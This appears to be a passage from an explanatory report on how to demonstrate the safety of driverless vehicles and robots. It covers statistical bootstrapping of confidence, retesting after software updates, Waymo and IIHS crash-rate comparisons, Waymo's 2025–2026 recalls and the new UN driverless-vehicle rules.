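Companies often start with a few vehicles and add more as the record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow this way. They claim that the fleet will probably have no accident over a limited further period, rather than trying to prove that p is extremely small.

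The assessor starts with a probability P that the controller has no dangerous faults at all, so that p is exactly zero. If the fleet has completed T vehicle-months without an accident, the chance that it will complete another kT is at least the smallest value of

(P + (1−P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1−P)x),

where x is the chance that a faulty controller would have survived the first T. The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. With a P of 92% and a k of 5, the result is about 95%. Each clean month therefore supports five more at that confidence level.

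In one of their cases, five vehicles work in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for 24 months with a clean record. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would last five vehicles ten years. But if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses 5t + 5t² vehicle-months in t months and reaches 600 after about ten months. By then, the clean record has grown to 720 vehicle-months and supports another 3,600, enough for about 18 more months of growth. If the company adds only three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period covered never falls below 15.4 months.

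Most of the 95% confidence comes from the initial 92%. If P is 50%, 95% confidence covers a future period only a fifth as long as the past record, and if P is 7%, only a twenty-fifth as long. At 7%, a clean year for a fleet of constant size could support that confidence for about the next two weeks. Bishop and colleagues consider a fault-free controller plausible for simple machines in controlled places, but not for cars on public roads.

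For road cars, they suggest using the method only in early trials. If a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, 100 vehicle-months of 10,000 kilometres each carry about a 1% risk of an accident, which is close enough to zero for this purpose. With 80% initial confidence in that rate and a target of 90%, each accident-free vehicle-month justifies three more. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months would justify another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. A single accident removes all the confidence gained. The method also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, which is rarely true of a car whose maker updates its software frequently.

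### Retesting after an update

An update creates a different controller, even when it is meant to repair a fault, as in Waymo's recalls. Full retesting requires the fewest assumptions. The company freezes the new version and runs 2,995 new random deliveries, or 35,940 a year if it updates the robot monthly.

Regression testing takes much less work. Engineers rerun a fixed list of scenarios, usually including past failures, to check that the new version still handles them. Passing these tests supports a claim about the whole operating domain only if the update can't break anything outside the list. That assumption may be reasonable for a small change to one rule, but retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere.

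A company can sometimes reuse an old random test instead. Suppose the old version passed 2,995 random simulated deliveries, and the simulator can repeat each one exactly. If the new version issues identical commands throughout 2,955 of them, those outcomes are the same, so reviewers have to judge only the other 40. This works only if the simulator is realistic and the developers haven't used the results to design the update. It also saves little work after retraining, because a retrained network usually changes its commands at least slightly in every run.

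| Approach | New checks to claim p below 0.1% | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | 2,995 | The new deliveries are a random sample of current conditions |
| Repeat of an old random simulation | One for each run with different commands | The simulator is realistic and the developers didn't use the results |
| Regression tests | The number of scenarios on the list, but they support the claim only under the assumption | The update can't cause failures outside the list |
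| "No worse" argument, after 830 clean deliveries | None if certain, about 240 with 99% confidence | The assessor can justify that confidence and the initial 90% |

The "no worse" argument uses the same formula for a software update as for a move to a new city. Bishop and colleagues say that if developers can show convincingly that an update doesn't reduce safety, the old record still counts and can only underestimate the new version's safety. They also warn that repairs to machine learning systems may fail to lower p, or may make it rise and fall from version to version. Running both versions side by side can reveal a large deterioration. But distinguishing two very low failure rates usually takes more runs than a full retest, so 99% confidence that an update is harmless has to come mainly from knowing exactly what it changed.

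## What driverless fleets and the rules for them show

Waymo regularly updates its cars' software and adds new cities, so its safety record combines many versions and places. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas: Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). Other driverless-car companies publish little or no mileage data, so it is impossible to calculate their crash rates.

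### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
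| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it reports avoiding. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human rates as known and the crashes as independent. An earlier update by Waymo (2026), which covered more than 220 million miles through March, gave almost the same reductions: 94%, 82% and 82%.

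The human crash rates come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because its own rate counts each Waymo car in a crash. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by human miles would understate the human rate by almost half.

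The intervals don't cover all of the uncertainty. According to a national estimate, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, below the interval's lower bound. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

The figure for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo classifies crashes from police reports, and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to involve serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

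The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of all their injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169.

### An independent count by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that driverless-car companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Many of these reports describe events that no human driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

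The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human at the wheel or weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

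Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver by then, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Difference from the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% lower |
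| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3% higher |

The IIHS press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4% for Austin. The difference doesn't matter, because Waymo had two crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1.9. The 95% interval for Austin runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

The main weakness is that Teoh and colleagues had to judge which crashes people would report. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. They conclude that their count of reportable crashes is probably too high, which would understate Waymo's advantage. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted as reportable, so the check doesn't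 show whether their count is too high or too low.

Waymo cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars reduce injuries, but they don't show that the software drives better.

The choice of human benchmark can affect the result more than chance does. In San Francisco, the human injury crash rate was about 1.3 per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data and 6.71 in Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues used only police-reported crashes and included Oakland and other surrounding areas, where Waymo's cars didn't drive at the time. Waymo added unreported crashes and gave more weight to the busiest areas it serves. Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but the percentage difference in a given city depends heavily on these choices.

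### Why 275 million miles wouldn't settle the death rate

Kalra and Paddock argue that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. At its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have reached that mileage in early July.

But Waymo's three most serious crashes are in a category that includes both serious injuries and deaths. If one of them killed someone, the required distance would rise to 435 million miles, or to 578 million if two did.

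The result also depends on the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covered all types of road nationally. On ordinary streets in Waymo's first four cities, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. A fleet would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Human drivers at that rate would have had about six such crashes in 271 million miles, so a fleet could have one in that distance and still show a lower rate with the same confidence, but not two.

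Even a record with no deaths would cover a mix of software versions. If one version stayed in use for a whole quarter and drove 50 million miles without a death, those miles would show only that its death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Counting miles driven by earlier versions requires evidence that later versions are no worse.

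Phoenix's share of Waymo's driverless miles has also fallen, from 56% of those driven up to the end of 2024 to 29% of those since. According to Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have almost four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for this difference, so its comparison with human drivers can be fair for the miles already driven. The comparison doesn't show how the cars would do in a city with heavy snow, because none of the five areas gets much.

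### Three conditions hidden by the average

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo filed three recalls with NHTSA. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it carried out the recalls by changing their software or restricting where and when they could drive.

| Condition | Cars affected | Events identified | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, November 5–17, 2025 |
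| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Restrictions at times and places with a higher flood risk, from April 20, 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | Restrictions on freeway driving, then a software update, June 16–29, 2026 |

The school-bus fault came from a software update, so miles driven before the update couldn't have revealed it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. That design caused no known problem until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

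The November 2025 update corrected that decision, but it didn't end illegal passes. In the Austin case, a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus eight weeks after the update had reached every car. The mistake was different, but a child getting off the bus would have faced the same danger.

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so the fault added nothing to the company's crash rate. Waymo would need 299 randomly chosen encounters with stopped school buses, all without a violation, to show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1% of them. Readers can't tell from total mileage how many such encounters took place.

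The flood recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software dating back to March 2022, and the company had driven more than 220 million miles before this event led to a recall.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which the cars were approved to operate, using weather controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on May 6. The restriction makes the cars safer immediately, but later miles will provide little evidence about how they handle floods. If Waymo lifts the restriction after a software change, it will need to test flood handling separately.

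The construction-zone events happened in clusters. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Some cars failed to recognise the works or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

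All 13 events happened on three days in cars running the same software, so they aren't 13 independent failures. They are better evidence of how one fault can affect several cars at once, as the San Francisco blackout did.

Waymo suspended freeway driving in May and began resuming it on June 25. It reported no collisions or injuries from the work zone incidents that led to its recall, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Besides the software update, Waymo added ways for remote staff to help a car that enters a construction zone. Its published comparison with human drivers uses benchmarks for surface streets only, so it isn't designed to measure safety on freeways.

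### What the UN rules require

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), under which authorities approve vehicles, and a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country has to implement through its own regulatory process.

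The rules have four main parts:

1. A safety management system sets out how the manufacturer handles risk from development until after release, and auditors examine it.
2. The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that the tests are credible. An amendment in June also required it to document the limits of each set of simulation tools.
3. A safety case brings together claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
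4. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports serious events to the authorities.

For the delivery robot, one claim in a safety case might be that p is below 1 in 1,000. The evidence could be 2,995 deliveries without a failure, and the argument would have to include reasons to believe that those deliveries represent ordinary use and that the checks would have caught a failure.

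UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Waymo's and the IIHS's comparisons use a different standard, because their human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The choice of standard could change a result. If competent drivers in San Francisco crashed 40% less often than the average driver there, their crash rate would be slightly lower than the one Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo in the city.

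None of the published accounts of the rules mentions a minimum number of tests or miles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm analysis, describes the draft Global Technical Regulation as a "safety assurance" approach that doesn't rely on explicit performance metrics. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

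The drafts contain some numbers. Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) include a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table on fallback manoeuvres, and a requirement to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. These are design requirements and don't limit how often a vehicle may fail. Countries may still add their own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said the country's national regulation would include more detailed provisions.

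### Safety cases or numerical thresholds

The main argument for a safety case is that one number can't cover all the ways a vehicle might fail. A rule requiring 275 million miles without a death would be impossible to meet before release, and meeting it later wouldn't prove that the cars stop for school buses. A fixed list of test scenarios would also encourage companies to design for the list. A safety case can include evidence about each dangerous condition. Monitoring can then catch faults that earlier tests missed; all three recalls came from events on the road.

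Terms such as "unreasonable risk" don't specify the tolerance ε or the confidence 1−δ, so one authority might accept 300 tests of a dangerous situation without a failure while another might ask for 3,000. The manufacturer also writes the safety case, so it can choose the claims that its evidence supports best. Publishing a threshold in advance would make it harder to change the threshold after seeing the results, and would let outsiders compare companies.

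Setting thresholds also requires data that outsiders can check. Teoh and colleagues want the US government to require every company to report its driverless mileage by month and place, and to describe crashes in a standard way. They read each crash description for their own study, and say this method is unsustainable as fleets grow. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by a single viral video. He doesn't propose a particular limit.

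A limit on injury crashes would be practical for a large fleet. Suppose a regulator allowed a new software version at most five injury crashes in its first 3 million miles. A version that crashed at the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 per million miles, would have about a 3% chance of passing, while one that crashed at Waymo's rate of 0.67 would have a 98% chance. Waymo's fleet could finish the test in less than a week, but one week's weather and traffic aren't a random sample of a year's, and the test would have missed the school-bus fault.
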